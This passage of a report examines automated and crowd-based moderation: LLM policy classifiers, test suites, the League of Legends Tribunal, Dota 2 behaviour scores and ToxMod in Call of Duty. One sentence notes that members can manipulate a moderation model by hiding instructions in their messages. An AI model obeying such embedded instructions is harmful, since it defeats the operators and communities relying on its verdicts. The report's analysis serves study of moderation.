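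Two of the researchers then reviewed the models' disagreements. They could prefer the passages cited by Gemma or by Qwen, or answer "both" or "neither", and they preferred Gemma's in 51% of cases. Agreement between the two reviewers was low, with a kappa of 0.25 for the cited passages and 0.27 for the verdicts. When one model labelled a post "rude" and the other labelled it "safe", the reviewers agreed on which verdict was better only 40% of the time. One post directed a crude sexual insult at Christ and the reader. Gemma labelled it intolerance towards Christians and Qwen labelled it rudeness. One reviewer accepted both labels, and the other preferred Gemma's.

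Reviewers from outside the project, or Bluesky's own moderators, might have agreed more. Still, the researchers had agreed well on the full set of posts, so their low agreement on these posts suggests that people found them difficult too. An operator could run two models and send the posts they disagree about to a person, but that person would often have no clearly correct reading to apply.

### Exceptions and conditions

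Real policies contain rules that modify each other. An operator might forbid insults, make an exception for private parties, and then add that the exception lapses if someone asks the speaker to stop. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such rules. It used 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

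| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | The same model, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same structure in invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

An exact match is a strict test. If a model judges each of *n* rules correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability *a*ⁿ. GPT-5.5's results then correspond to an *a* of about 96% for the first two kinds of policy and 94% for the third. Its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could come entirely from the larger number of rules. For gpt-oss-safeguard, *a* falls from 94% to 87% and then to 83%, so the exceptions and conditions clearly made it less accurate. It did much better when the researchers presented one rule at a time with the related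 rules already picked out, but this required many more calls to the model.

Some of these errors may be in the answer key. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models decided by majority vote which rules each conversation broke. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with over 90% of the results.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models often matched a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was a denial, so they treated a claim that the chatbot had only reported as one it endorsed. The models also applied exceptions because of a single phrase, even when the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not hold. In a game, a model that made these errors would penalise a player who repeats an insult to object to it, or excuse one who adds "just kidding" to a threat.

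### Reclaimed slurs and the systems' own policies

Chance and Chang tested four general models and four moderation systems on the 300 posts with reclaimable slurs that community members had labelled. They measured agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than random guessing. A system that labelled every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time, and only two systems beat that, both with extra definitions in the prompt.

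The raters barely agreed with each other, so low agreement with the majority label does not by itself show that a system is bad. Comparing verdicts with the system's own policy partly avoids this problem. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use within a community does not fit that definition. The model nevertheless flagged many reclaimed posts, especially those with the n-word or the f-word, and nearly always gave hate as the category. If the posts really were reclaimed, these flags were wrong under the system's own policy.

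WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. Its documentation lists hate speech as a category without defining it, and its output does not include the category of a text, so nobody can check a flag against a policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WildGuard because its makers designed it for conversations with chatbots, and the researchers had to count "harmful request" as "derogatory", although the posts were not requests.

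The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This helped some models and harmed others. When Gemma 2 changed a verdict, the new one was usually correct, but Llama 3's changes were more often wrong than right. When the researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the sentence made the model more lenient in general and no better at telling reclaimed from derogatory use. An operator could have achieved much of the same effect by raising the score at which a post counts as a violation.

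The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt, yet it became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*. Descriptions specific to one slur, such as "affectionately", largely disappeared. If a model repeats the policy's vocabulary whichever verdict it gives, its explanation gives a sanctioned person little evidence of how it reached that verdict. These general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may classify such posts more accurately.

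### Can a prompt govern a community?

Policy prompts have advantages for communities that write their own rules. Members can read the exact text that the model applies, object to a clause and change it the same day. Two servers can use the same model with different rules. OpenAI's user guide suggests running a draft policy on content before adopting it. Before voting on a proposed rule, members could then see which of last month's messages it would have punished. A classifier trained on labels has no policy text to amend, and few volunteer communities could afford to retrain one.

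Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that these advantages do not give communities control. A moderation prompt is usually one layer in a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of its customers. A community may therefore believe it has set a rule when it has only added a lower-ranking instruction. Members can also try to manipulate the model by hiding instructions in their messages.

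Neumann and colleagues' second argument is that letting a model decide cases can harm the community. Volunteer moderators learn its norms by applying them, discussing hard cases and revising the guidelines. If a model takes over the cases, the volunteers lose that experience and become worse at noticing when a rule no longer fits. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that members cannot get around it, and reword rules that the model misapplies. The community's norms then depend on what the current model can handle. Neumann and colleagues add that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, and conclude that it should only assist people who can.

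They offer no experiment of their own, and some of these problems depend on how a community sets up its system. A community that uses a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard controls the whole prompt and can keep the same version for years, so an update cannot suddenly change its norms. The model's training still influences its verdicts, and the results on changed policies show how strong that influence can be. Publishing the prompt would address the concern about secrecy but make evasion easier. The loss of expertise is harder to prevent. Volunteers could stay in practice by judging a random sample of cases before seeing the model's verdicts, which would also measure how often the model disagrees with them.

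The policy text may also come from outside the community. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts a complete moderation policy from a short description and web searches. In several domains, models did about as well with its drafts as with sections written by experts. That comparison measures whether a policy leads to the expected labels, not whether the people under it would accept it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. A small community that adopts such a text takes on norms its members did not write, although they can read and edit them.

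### Test suites and the norms in their answer keys

Members who cannot inspect a model can still test it. A functional test suite is a collection of short cases, each with an expected answer, grouped by the ability they test. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, an influential early suite for hate speech. They interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research and wrote 3,728 cases for 29 tests. Many cases differ from another by only a word or two, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", so a classifier that reacts only to the mention of a group gets one of them wrong.

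The suite exposed faults that an overall accuracy figure does not show. Perspective API correctly classified at least 95% of cases on most tests of hateful content, but only 28% of reclaimed slurs, 16% of replies that quoted hate in order to condemn it, and 4% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". These results are six years old, and the method is now more useful than the figures.

The answer key reflects the researchers' own norms. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or a race, so "Death to all capitalists" and "I will hurt you" both count as non-hateful. If a game operator forbids all threats, its system should flag the second sentence, but doing so would fail the test. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". Partly because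 of such choices, the people who checked the cases agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93). The suite therefore tests for mistakes on clear cases and reveals little about how a system handles contested ones. The researchers also point out that passing a test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness.

A later audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), used existing labelled datasets to test moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. It sent them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The services often flagged texts just for mentioning a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, but only half of the 400 were labelled toxic, so at least 185 harmless texts were wrongly flagged. The services also missed much of the hate speech that contained no slurs. On a partly machine-written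 collection of such texts, Jigsaw's Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others.

These error rates are only as reliable as the labels. On HateXplain, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 41% of the posts labelled harmless, but workers had disagreed about nearly half the posts in that collection. Some of those errors may therefore be verdicts that one of the three workers shared. Hartmann and colleagues recognised this problem and added a test that needs no labels. They replaced the name of a dominant group in neutral sentences with that of a marginalised one and checked whether the score changed. This test also relies on a norm, that such sentences should score the same whichever group they mention, but few people would dispute it.

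An operator can use the same method to test which distinctions its system makes. It could submit "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial" with only friends in the channel, with a stranger present, and after one of the friends has asked the speaker to stop. If the verdict never changes, the system is ignoring the listeners and the request, even if its policy prompt mentions them. Someone must write down the right answer for each version before any verdict can be counted as a failure, and the friends and the stranger would write different answers. If the operator publishes its cases and expected answers, both sides can at least see whose answer it chose.

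## Player reports, player juries and behaviour scores in games

Xbox publishes sample remarks with verdicts, but Jiang and colleagues could not find a code of conduct for most multiplayer games on Steam. Where written rules are thin or missing, players' reactions determine much of what counts as misconduct. Players choose whom to report, a jury or a program decides which reports to uphold, and in some games the result feeds a running score that carries over into later matches.

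### What games forbid

The 350 games with a code share 261 documents, because some companies use one text for several titles. Jiang and colleagues trained a language model to sort the passages by topic, then measured how much each game's wording differed from the rest. The wording varied least in passages on hate and harassment, and most in those on spoiling other people's play, unauthorised trading and evading moderation. Idle Clans, for example, forbids stealing items from a clan's vault, and World of Warships forbids exploiting its physics. The codes often specify exactly which tricks count as cheating, but their passages on abuse usually give a standard list of protected groups. They mention punishments more often than the process that leads to them, and they rarely give the threshold at which the company acts.

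Among games with fewer than 10,000 player reviews, those with a code of conduct drew a larger share of complaints about toxicity, possibly because companies write codes mainly in response to trouble. The study counted only separate English-language codes on official sites, so a game with rules only in its terms of service counted as having no code.

Abuse seems to differ from game to game, so a standard passage on abuse may not be enough. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 20.2 million chat messages from viewers of 14 games on Twitch, a streaming site, by Twitch's own categories. The model labelled 2.4% of the messages toxic, with rates from 0.7% for Minecraft to 4.0% for Red Dead Redemption 2, and 3.3% for League of Legends. The mixture of insults, threats, slurs and swearing also differed between almost all pairs of games. Threats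 and calls for violence were the main problem in 12% of toxic messages about multiplayer shooters, but in 34% of those about single-player shooters. A single-player game has no human opponent to threaten, so some of these viewers may have been wishing harm on fictional characters.

These figures describe viewers, not players, and cover only messages that Twitch's filters and the streamers' moderators had left up. If a game's streamers moderate strictly, its viewers will look more polite than they are. The labels are also rough. On 100 sample messages, three researchers agreed with the model about as well as with one another (average kappas of 0.53 and 0.55). When they sorted the toxic messages by type, their agreement with one another was only 0.32.

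Fuchs and colleagues recommend adapting moderation to each game's typical problems. This helps an operator decide what to look for, but not how much to allow in a game where insults are normal. In October 2026, the makers of the team shooter Marvel Rivals said they would not treat toxic speech as acceptable just because it is common, according to GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals addresses the game's toxic speech problem*.

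### How the League of Legends Tribunal worked

From May 2011, Riot Games used a system called the Tribunal to let experienced League of Legends players decide what behaviour was acceptable, by voting on whether to punish people whom others had reported. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) describes how a case reached these voters.

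After a match, a player could report each of the other nine once, under one of ten categories. These included offensive language, verbal abuse and "intentional feeding", which means dying on purpose to strengthen the other team. Riot kept three categories, including "unskilled player", out of the Tribunal. Once a player had received hundreds of reports, Riot randomly selected up to five of the reported matches and combined them into a case. Reviewers saw the full chat logs, everyone's results and the reporters' comments, with the names removed. About 100 to 150 reviewers voted on each case, and the majority decided. Players found guilty could be banned for a week, a few months or longer, sometimes permanently.

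A jury this large gives stable verdicts, as a large panel of raters does, but players who hold a minority view on whether a kind of remark is acceptable will almost never win a case about it.

Riot rewarded reviewers for siding with the majority. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) reports that Riot at first paid them in-game points worth about two cents for each vote that matched the verdict. It later dropped the payments but kept an accuracy score and a ranking. A reviewer who wanted to do well therefore had to guess how the others would vote. Someone who found a remark cruel, but expected most players to excuse it, did better by voting to pardon. To discourage careless voting, Riot limited how many cases a reviewer could see in a day, set a minimum time for each decision and let reviewers skip difficult cases.

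### What makes people report

In April 2013, Kwak and colleagues collected all the available cases from North America, Western Europe and South Korea, which contained 10.9 million reports on 1.46 million accused players. Whether players reported someone depended on much more than what the accused had done.

Most witnesses did not report what they saw. The median match in the data had one report, although at least four teammates could usually see the conduct. The data included only matches with at least one report, so players in general must have reported even less often.

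Players were much more likely to report when someone asked them to. Kwak and colleagues studied matches in which a player sabotaged their own team, which helps the opponents. When the word "report" appeared in the chat shared by both teams, the odds that an opponent filed a report were 16 times as high. If opponents reported in 5% of matches without a request, they would report in 46% of matches with one. The researchers conclude that games should encourage people to report. But players probably ask for reports when the sabotage is blatant, so the request may explain only part of the increase.

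Players accused of abuse also ask others to file reports. Kwak and Blackburn (2014), in *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game*, compared the chat of accused players with that of opponents who had not reported them. "Report noob" was one of the ten two-word phrases most typical of the accused. Kwak and Blackburn interpret it as a player urging teammates to report someone whom the player blames.

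Players also seem to go easier on their own team. Everyone in a match can see an offensive player name, but in 23,966 matches only opponents reported it, and in 16,339 only teammates did. Kwak and colleagues attribute the difference to loyalty, but head count explains about half of it. An accused player has five opponents and four teammates, so opponents would file 1.25 times as many reports even if nobody were loyal. The actual ratio is 1.47.

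Players accused of sabotage had won fewer than 15% of the matches they were reported for. Sabotage causes defeats, but defeated players also look for someone to blame. Reviewers pardoned accused players less often when they had lost, although Kwak and colleagues had expected reviewers to see through such blame and pardon them more often. Perhaps the reports were mostly sound, or perhaps the reviewers, who could see the result, also blamed the accused for the defeat.

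### Pardons in three regions

Reviewers pardoned about 16% of the accused overall, but the rate differed by region and by offence.

| | North America | Western Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that ended in a pardon | 19.1% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Reports of abusive language that ended in a pardon | 14.3% | 9.7% | 17.1% |
| Reports of sabotage that ended in an overwhelming vote to punish | 27% | 24% | 48% |

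The first row counts cases and the others count reports, so a player with many reports has more effect on those rows. Matches with more reports also led to punishment more often. The first two rows therefore do not show that reviewers were stricter about abusive language than about other offences.

These figures also don't mean that more than 80% of reports were justified. Only players with hundreds of reports came before the Tribunal, and reviewers saw only matches in which those players had been reported. A player reported in 200 of 250 matches and another reported in 200 of 5,000 could both come before reviewers with five bad matches, and the case would not show the second player's 4,800 matches without a report. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how accused players behaved in other matches, or how players normally behave.

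The researchers had predicted the pattern in South Korea. They expected Korean players to be harder on sabotage and more forgiving towards someone who berates a weak teammate, because they believed Korean players put the group's success first. They connect this with *wang-tta*, a Korean term for isolating and bullying the worst player in a group of peers. The figures fit the prediction, and the difference on sabotage is large.

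The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody measured what the reviewers valued. Several other differences between South Korea and the other regions could produce the same figures. Its Tribunal opened in November 2012, eighteen months after the others, so its cases came from a shorter and later period. Korean players may also have used the headings differently, and so sent reviewers clearer cases of sabotage. On abusive language, the pardon rates of North America and Western Europe differ by 4.6 percentage points, although the theory treats both as individualist, while those of North America and South Korea differ by only 2.8. With millions of reports, none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance, but the amount of data does not help to identify their cause. A better test would give reviewers in all three regions the same cases in translation.

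### A classifier trained on the verdicts

Blackburn and Kwak trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict the Tribunal's verdicts. They described each case by 534 features, including how often the accused player had died, how many people had filed reports and how pleasant the accused player's words were. They measured pleasantness using a list of 1,034 English words that Americans had rated for it.

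The classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.80, meaning that if it compared a random punished player with a random pardoned one, it would rate the punished player as more likely guilty 80% of the time. AUC does not measure accuracy. In North America, a program that punished everyone would match 81% of the verdicts but have an AUC of only 0.5. The classifier was better at identifying players whom reviewers had overwhelmingly voted to pardon (AUC 0.88) than those they had overwhelmingly voted to punish (0.75).

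Blackburn and Kwak got the best results by training their classifier only on cases with overwhelming majorities, even when they tested it on closer votes. A narrow majority and a near-unanimous one can both produce the label "punish", but the narrow one is much weaker evidence of what reviewers found wrong. A model trained on clear cases learns to distinguish a tirade of slurs from an ordinary bad game. It then judges a disputed remark by which of the two it resembles more, although players may disagree about something else, such as whether friends may insult each other in front of a stranger.

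The researchers suggest letting software decide the clear cases and leaving the rest to people. They think recognising clear innocence matters most, because a wrongly punished player may quit, while a wrongly pardoned one who misbehaves again will come back to the Tribunal. Software that only dismissed weak cases could not punish anyone, but when it dismissed a case wrongly, other players would have to keep playing with an abuser.

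The classifier's most useful features are also a reason for caution. The number and type of reports predicted verdicts about as well as the chat did (0.72 each). In the full model, the most informative feature was the pleasantness of the accused player's words, followed by the number of teammates' reports for verbal abuse and the number of messages the accused had sent in those matches. Reports therefore both brought players to trial and counted towards a prediction of guilt. The classifier also tends to predict guilt more often for talkative players, although talking a lot breaks no rule. This is a failure of what Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity.

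Individual words are also an unreliable sign of toxic behaviour. Kwak and Blackburn found that 867 of the 1,000 words that accused players used most were also among the 1,000 that ordinary players used most. These included a common swear word, so a filter that punished players for using it would punish many whom nobody had reported. "Garbage" and "uninstall" were among the ten words most typical of accused players. But the study counted everyone accused in North America as toxic, including the 19% whom reviewers pardoned, so the list partly reflects who gets reported.

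Blackburn and Kwak also compared the classifier with Riot's staff. A Riot employee had told a developers' conference in 2013 that the company's team agreed with the Tribunal about 80% of the time and was less lenient. The researchers concluded that software could replace the voters with no real loss of accuracy. This does not follow, because an AUC of 0.80 is not an agreement rate of 80%. Even if the classifier did match 80% of the Tribunal's verdicts, and its errors were independent of the staff's disagreements, it would agree with the staff only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The staff's 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because on the North American cases they could have matched the Tribunal 81% of the time by punishing everyone.

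### Scores in place of juries

Riot has since replaced the jury with its Instant Feedback System, which penalises players automatically. Penalties come faster, but players no longer vote on what the rule means.

Valve, which makes Dota 2, turns player reports into running scores. Until August 2023, the game had a single behaviour score, which only affected whom a player was matched with. Valve then added a communication score and made access to features depend on both scores. Steam Support's *Dota - Low Priority Matchmaking* describes a separate penalty called Low Priority. The table also draws on a reply from Steam Support that a player posted in *Valve got back to me about "behavior score"*.

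| | Behaviour and communication scores | Low Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reports, deliberate sabotage, abandoned matches | Reports, abandoned matches, inactivity, abuse of a character's abilities, teaming up with a penalised player |
| Consequences | A low behaviour score can cost a player ranked play, pausing and item rewards; a low communication score can cost them chat, voice and coaching | One game mode only, with no items or seasonal rewards |
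| What the player sees | A snapshot of each score | A summary of conduct over the last 15 games |
| Recovery | Playing matches without the listed conduct | Winning a set number of games, up to five |
| Correction by staff | None | None |

According to the posted reply, the scores rise if a player keeps playing without "exhibiting the above behavior". But the listed behavior includes being reported by other players, which a player cannot fully control. The reply also gives no weights, so a player cannot tell whether a drop came from one abandoned match or from ten reports.

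Low Priority is easier to understand, but players leave it by winning games, so weaker players serve a longer penalty for the same offence. A player who needs five wins will play ten games on average if they win half of them, and 12.5 if they win 40%. Players can also receive Low Priority because another member of their group abandoned a ranked match.

When a game ties features to a behaviour score, any error in the score does more harm. Soon after the 2023 update, a match stayed paused for over an hour because the remaining players' scores were too low to unpause it, according to esports.gg's *Dota 2 behavior score system traps 9 players in game* (2023). Valve then released an update that let anyone unpause after five seconds and fixed a bug that had wrongly set some players' scores to zero. By Valve's standard, any restrictions based on those zero scores were wrongful sanctions.

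Players also change their behaviour to suit a score, sometimes for the worse. An earlier version of Dota 2's system often matched friendly players, who had high scores, with beginners to give the newcomers pleasant teammates. Some of the friendly players were so frustrated by this that they tried to lower their own scores to get more experienced teammates, according to PCGamesN's *Dota 2 matchmaking behaviour score*. Valve responded by giving the score less weight in matchmaking.

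### How coordinated reports can sink an innocent player

Blackburn and Kwak mention complaints that people used an earlier Dota 2 report system, which muted players automatically, to harass innocent players. These complaints do not show how common the abuse was, but a hypothetical example shows how it can work.

Let a score rise by 50 after every match without a report and fall by 100 for every report, whether or not anyone checks it. Nadia is polite, plays fairly and starts at 5,000. Four friends who always play together dislike her, and all four report her whenever the game puts her on their team. Each of those matches costs her 400 points, which takes eight clean matches to win back. If *q* is the share of her matches that she plays with the group, her average change per match is

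50(1 − *q*) − 400*q* = 50 − 450*q*.

Her score falls in the long run if she meets the group in more than one match in nine. If she meets them in one match in five, she loses 40 points per match on average and is down to 3,000 after 50 matches. Dota 2 made that score the minimum for ranked play in 2023. If the four friends keep reporting her, her score will drop below the minimum and she will be locked out of ranked play, although she has broken none of the operator's written rules.

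The operator could count all reports from one group of friends as a single report. Nadia would then lose only 100 points in each match with them. Her average change would be 50 − 150*q*, so if she played one match in five with them, she would gain 20 points per match. But the rule would also protect someone who really had abused all four friends, because the score would drop by 100 instead of 400, so the operator again has to weigh wrongful sanctions against missed abuse.

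Checking reports before they count would protect Nadia better. Dota 2 already does this before it mutes anyone during a match, and Valve notifies people when their reports lead to action, according to GamingOnLinux's *New update for Dota 2 might pull me back in* (2023). Sabotage is harder to confirm, because a clumsy player and one who dies on purpose can have similar match records. Checks have mattered more since 2023, when Valve removed its limits on how many reports a player can file, as ONE Esports reported.

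Matchmaking can make the damage last. Suppose the game groups low scorers together, and they blame each other so readily that Nadia gets one undeserved report in 40% of her matches. Her score then changes by an average of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10 points per match. It keeps falling even if the four friends stop playing, and she cannot get out of the low-score pool through good behaviour alone.

### What an escalation rule can change

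Operators also have to decide how quickly penalties should grow. In October 2026, NetEase, the publisher of Marvel Rivals, increased its penalties for speech offences, especially severe or repeated ones (Kicevski, 2026, *Marvel Rivals Has Increased Speech Penalties and Pledges More Moderation*). Operators can rarely try several such rules on the same players, but they can compare them in a simulation.

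In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated a social platform with 10,000 users over 100 time steps. Every post had a harm score from 0 to 1. One of their strategies, a fixed ladder, chose the response to a post from its score alone.

| Harm score | Response | Average effect on the author's later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None | None |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Warning | Posts are 10% less harmful |
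| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reduced visibility | None |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Removal | Posts are 20% less harmful and 20% less frequent |
| Above 0.8 | Ban | No more posts |

Tessa and colleagues compared the ladder with doing nothing, with removing every post that scored above 0.7, and with two controllers from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Both controllers repeatedly compare the state of the whole platform with a target and choose the responses that should bring it closer. The planning controller predicts how each response will affect later behaviour. The error-correcting controller also factors in how long the platform has been off target and whether the gap is growing.

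The platform aimed to reduce harm while keeping activity and engagement (responses from other users) at the same levels as without moderation. For each of these three targets, the researchers took the gap between the actual and desired values, relative to the desired value, and squared it. The total loss is the sum of the three squares, so lower is better. They ran the simulation under normal conditions and with a temporary surge of harmful posts, such as a contentious election might cause.

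| Strategy | Loss from harm, normal conditions | Total loss, normal conditions | Total loss, surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.32 |
| Remove above 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| Fixed ladder | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Planning controller | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Error-correcting controller | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Under normal conditions, removing posts met the target for harm but reduced activity so much that it scored worse than doing nothing. The ladder did better because it used milder responses for milder posts. It lost most of this advantage during the surge, because more posts reached the threshold for a ban and the banned users did not return when the surge ended. The controllers relied mainly on removals during the surge, so more users remained afterwards.

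This ranking depends on the weight given to each target, and the researchers weighted all three equally. If harm counted more than 1.4 times as much as each of the others (0.645/0.462), removing posts would beat doing nothing under normal conditions. An operator that cared mostly about the people being abused could reasonably choose such a weight, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer one weight over another.

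The error-correcting controller also raises a fairness problem. During the surge, it responded more severely to posts with high harm scores than to equally harmful posts in normal times. Tessa and colleagues see this as a sensible adaptation to the state of the platform. A user who wrote such a post could object that the penalty grew because other people were behaving badly. An operator that wants equal treatment could keep its sanctions fixed and adapt only the responses that do not punish anyone, such as offering users stronger filters.

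Mild responses did well partly because of the model's assumptions. In the simulation, a warning permanently makes a user's later posts less harmful without making the user less active. Warnings therefore have almost no drawback, and a strategy that issues many of them will look good. Tessa and colleagues based the effects on earlier research, but simplified them and assumed that repeated effects add up. They also gave the controllers accurate information about the average effects, which a real operator would have to estimate.

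The model also assumes that every harm score is correct. It includes no disputes over whether a post was banter and no groups of friends filing false reports, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people a given ladder would sanction wrongly by anyone's standard. Its ladder depends on the severity of a single post, whereas games usually also count a player's earlier offences. A ban in a game can leave a team a player short, but the model has no teams. The simulation is useful for finding rules that could backfire, such as a ladder that empties a community during a bad week. Field studies are needed to find out whether a warning makes a real player behave better.

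## Field studies of automated moderation and its effect on behaviour

To find out whether a sanction changes conduct, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not. Platforms rarely withhold sanctions at random, because other users would have to put up with the abuse, so most studies use comparisons that the system produced by accident. Much of the evidence about games comes from Call of Duty, a series of online shooters published by Activision. The company has given data to academics, and some of its employees co-authored the resulting papers.

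### How ToxMod works in Call of Duty

ToxMod is Modulate's software for monitoring voice chat. Activision introduced it in Modern Warfare II and Warzone in North America on August 30, 2023, and extended it to every region except Asia with the release of Modern Warfare III that November. *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*, a case study by Modulate and Activision, describes three stages.

ToxMod first scans live speech for anything that might break Call of Duty's code of conduct. It then analyses the passages it picks out more closely, taking into account slang, tone of voice, cultural references and what the other players are saying. Finally, it passes the passages that very likely break the code to Activision for review. It does not make voiceprints or identify people by their voices.

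According to Modulate, the second stage can distinguish competitive banter from harassment. In the example of the two friends and the stranger, the software could detect the friend's laughter after "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial". But the stranger kept quiet, so the recording would contain no evidence of how she took it.

### The companies' figures

Modulate and Activision have published several results, each with a different starting point.

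| Published | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Exposure to toxicity down 25% in Modern Warfare II and Warzone | Early test in North America |
| June 2024 | Exposure down about 50% in Modern Warfare III, and repeat offenders down 8% a month | Period after the November 2023 launch |
| October 2024 | Exposure to disruptive voice chat down 43% | January 2024 |
| October 2024 | Repeat voice offenders down 67% in Modern Warfare III and Warzone | Before stronger enforcement began in June 2024 |
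| November 2025 | Repeat offences down 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone | December 2024 |

Accounts differ on which game had the 25% fall and which the 50% fall. The table follows the summary that accompanied the case study, Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation* (2024). GGRecon's *Call of Duty's war on 'toxic' gamers finally seems to be working*, an article based on Activision's announcement, also pairs the 50% with the 8%. However, it describes the 50% as a fall in "severe instances of disruptive voice chat" and the 8% as a total, not a monthly rate. A fall of 8% every month compounds to 63% in a year.

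The 25% fall given in the summary is less certain. The case study reports that at least 25% of Modern Warfare II players in the control group were exposed to severe harassment. The fall may be a separate result or a misdescription of this figure, and the published documents do not make clear which.

The North American test is the strongest evidence here because it compared a treatment group, in which moderators acted on what ToxMod found, with a control group. A new season or a holiday would affect both groups. Modulate also reports that the treatment group had more active players than the control group, and that the gap grew over 21 days. But the company does not explain how it assigned players to the groups, or whether players from both groups could meet in the same match. If they could, the control group would also have benefited from the sanctions, and the test would understate the effect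 of moderation.

ToxMod also found that only about 23% of player reports contained actionable evidence of a violation of Call of Duty's code of conduct, as the software applies it. Some of the rest may have been malicious or mistaken, while others may have concerned real abuse that the software missed. The figure is a good reason not to punish people on reports alone, but it does not show how many reports were false.

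The later results compare one period with another and have no control group. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) also reports that 80% of players who had received a voice sanction did not offend again, but many of them might not have been caught again even without the sanction. For example, a player with a 1% chance of being flagged in each match has an 82% chance of getting through the next 20 matches without a flag.

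Exposure can fall for a similar reason. Call of Duty does not define the term, but if it means the share of players who heard something toxic in a given month, it falls whenever people play less, as they often do once a game is no longer new. In the first month of Modern Warfare III, ToxMod flagged about one player in 2,700 per match. If a player can hear 12 others in each match, and flags are independent, the chance of hearing at least one flagged speaker is 25% over about 65 matches and about 13% over half as many.

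The most recent report, Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025), counts over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million stronger measures, such as chat restrictions and forced name changes, since the launch of Black Ops 6. It presents both this total, which is more than double that of two years earlier, and a fall in repeat offences as signs of progress. Both could be, but a company that treats more sanctions and fewer offences alike as success will find good news in almost any data. The report includes one measure from outside the moderation system, social media mentions of disruptive play, which fell by 46% in early 2025 compared with the previous five months. That earlier period included the launch of Black Ops 6, when people were probably posting more about everything in the game.

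### What happens after a sanction

*Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of sanctions in a commercial game. The estimates here come from the preprint (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024). The study used records from Modern Warfare II between February and April 2023, before the game adopted ToxMod. Players filed the reports and human moderators confirmed them, so the study provides evidence about the effects of sanctions, not about automated detection.

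Because some sanctions came late, the researchers could make two comparisons. They first compared players whom moderators sanctioned on the day of the report with players sanctioned at least a week later, whose behaviour during that week shows how offenders act without a sanction. They then compared both groups in the week after the sanction, to see whether a sanction within three days works better than one that takes a week or more.

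The study measured how many reports players received per match and how many days they played. To make the groups comparable, it used a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of who gets sanctioned quickly with a model of how players would behave afterwards. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided the data include every relevant difference between the groups.

| Offence | Same day compared with no sanction yet: reports per match | Days played | Within three days compared with a week or more: reports per match | Days played |
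|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | −70% | −11% | −61% | −9% |
| Offensive name | −46% | −4% | −36% | +7% |
| Text chat | −31% | −5% | −42% | +10% |
| Voice chat | −25% to −30% | −12% | −30% | +1% |

Reports fell for every type of offence after players were sanctioned, and fell further when sanctions came faster. Some players also played less. If reports per match fall by 28% and matches by 12%, the total number of reports falls by 37%, so an operator that tracked only the total would mistake some of the drop in play for better behaviour. Li and colleagues consider it a valid outcome if people who play mainly to disrupt the game quit.

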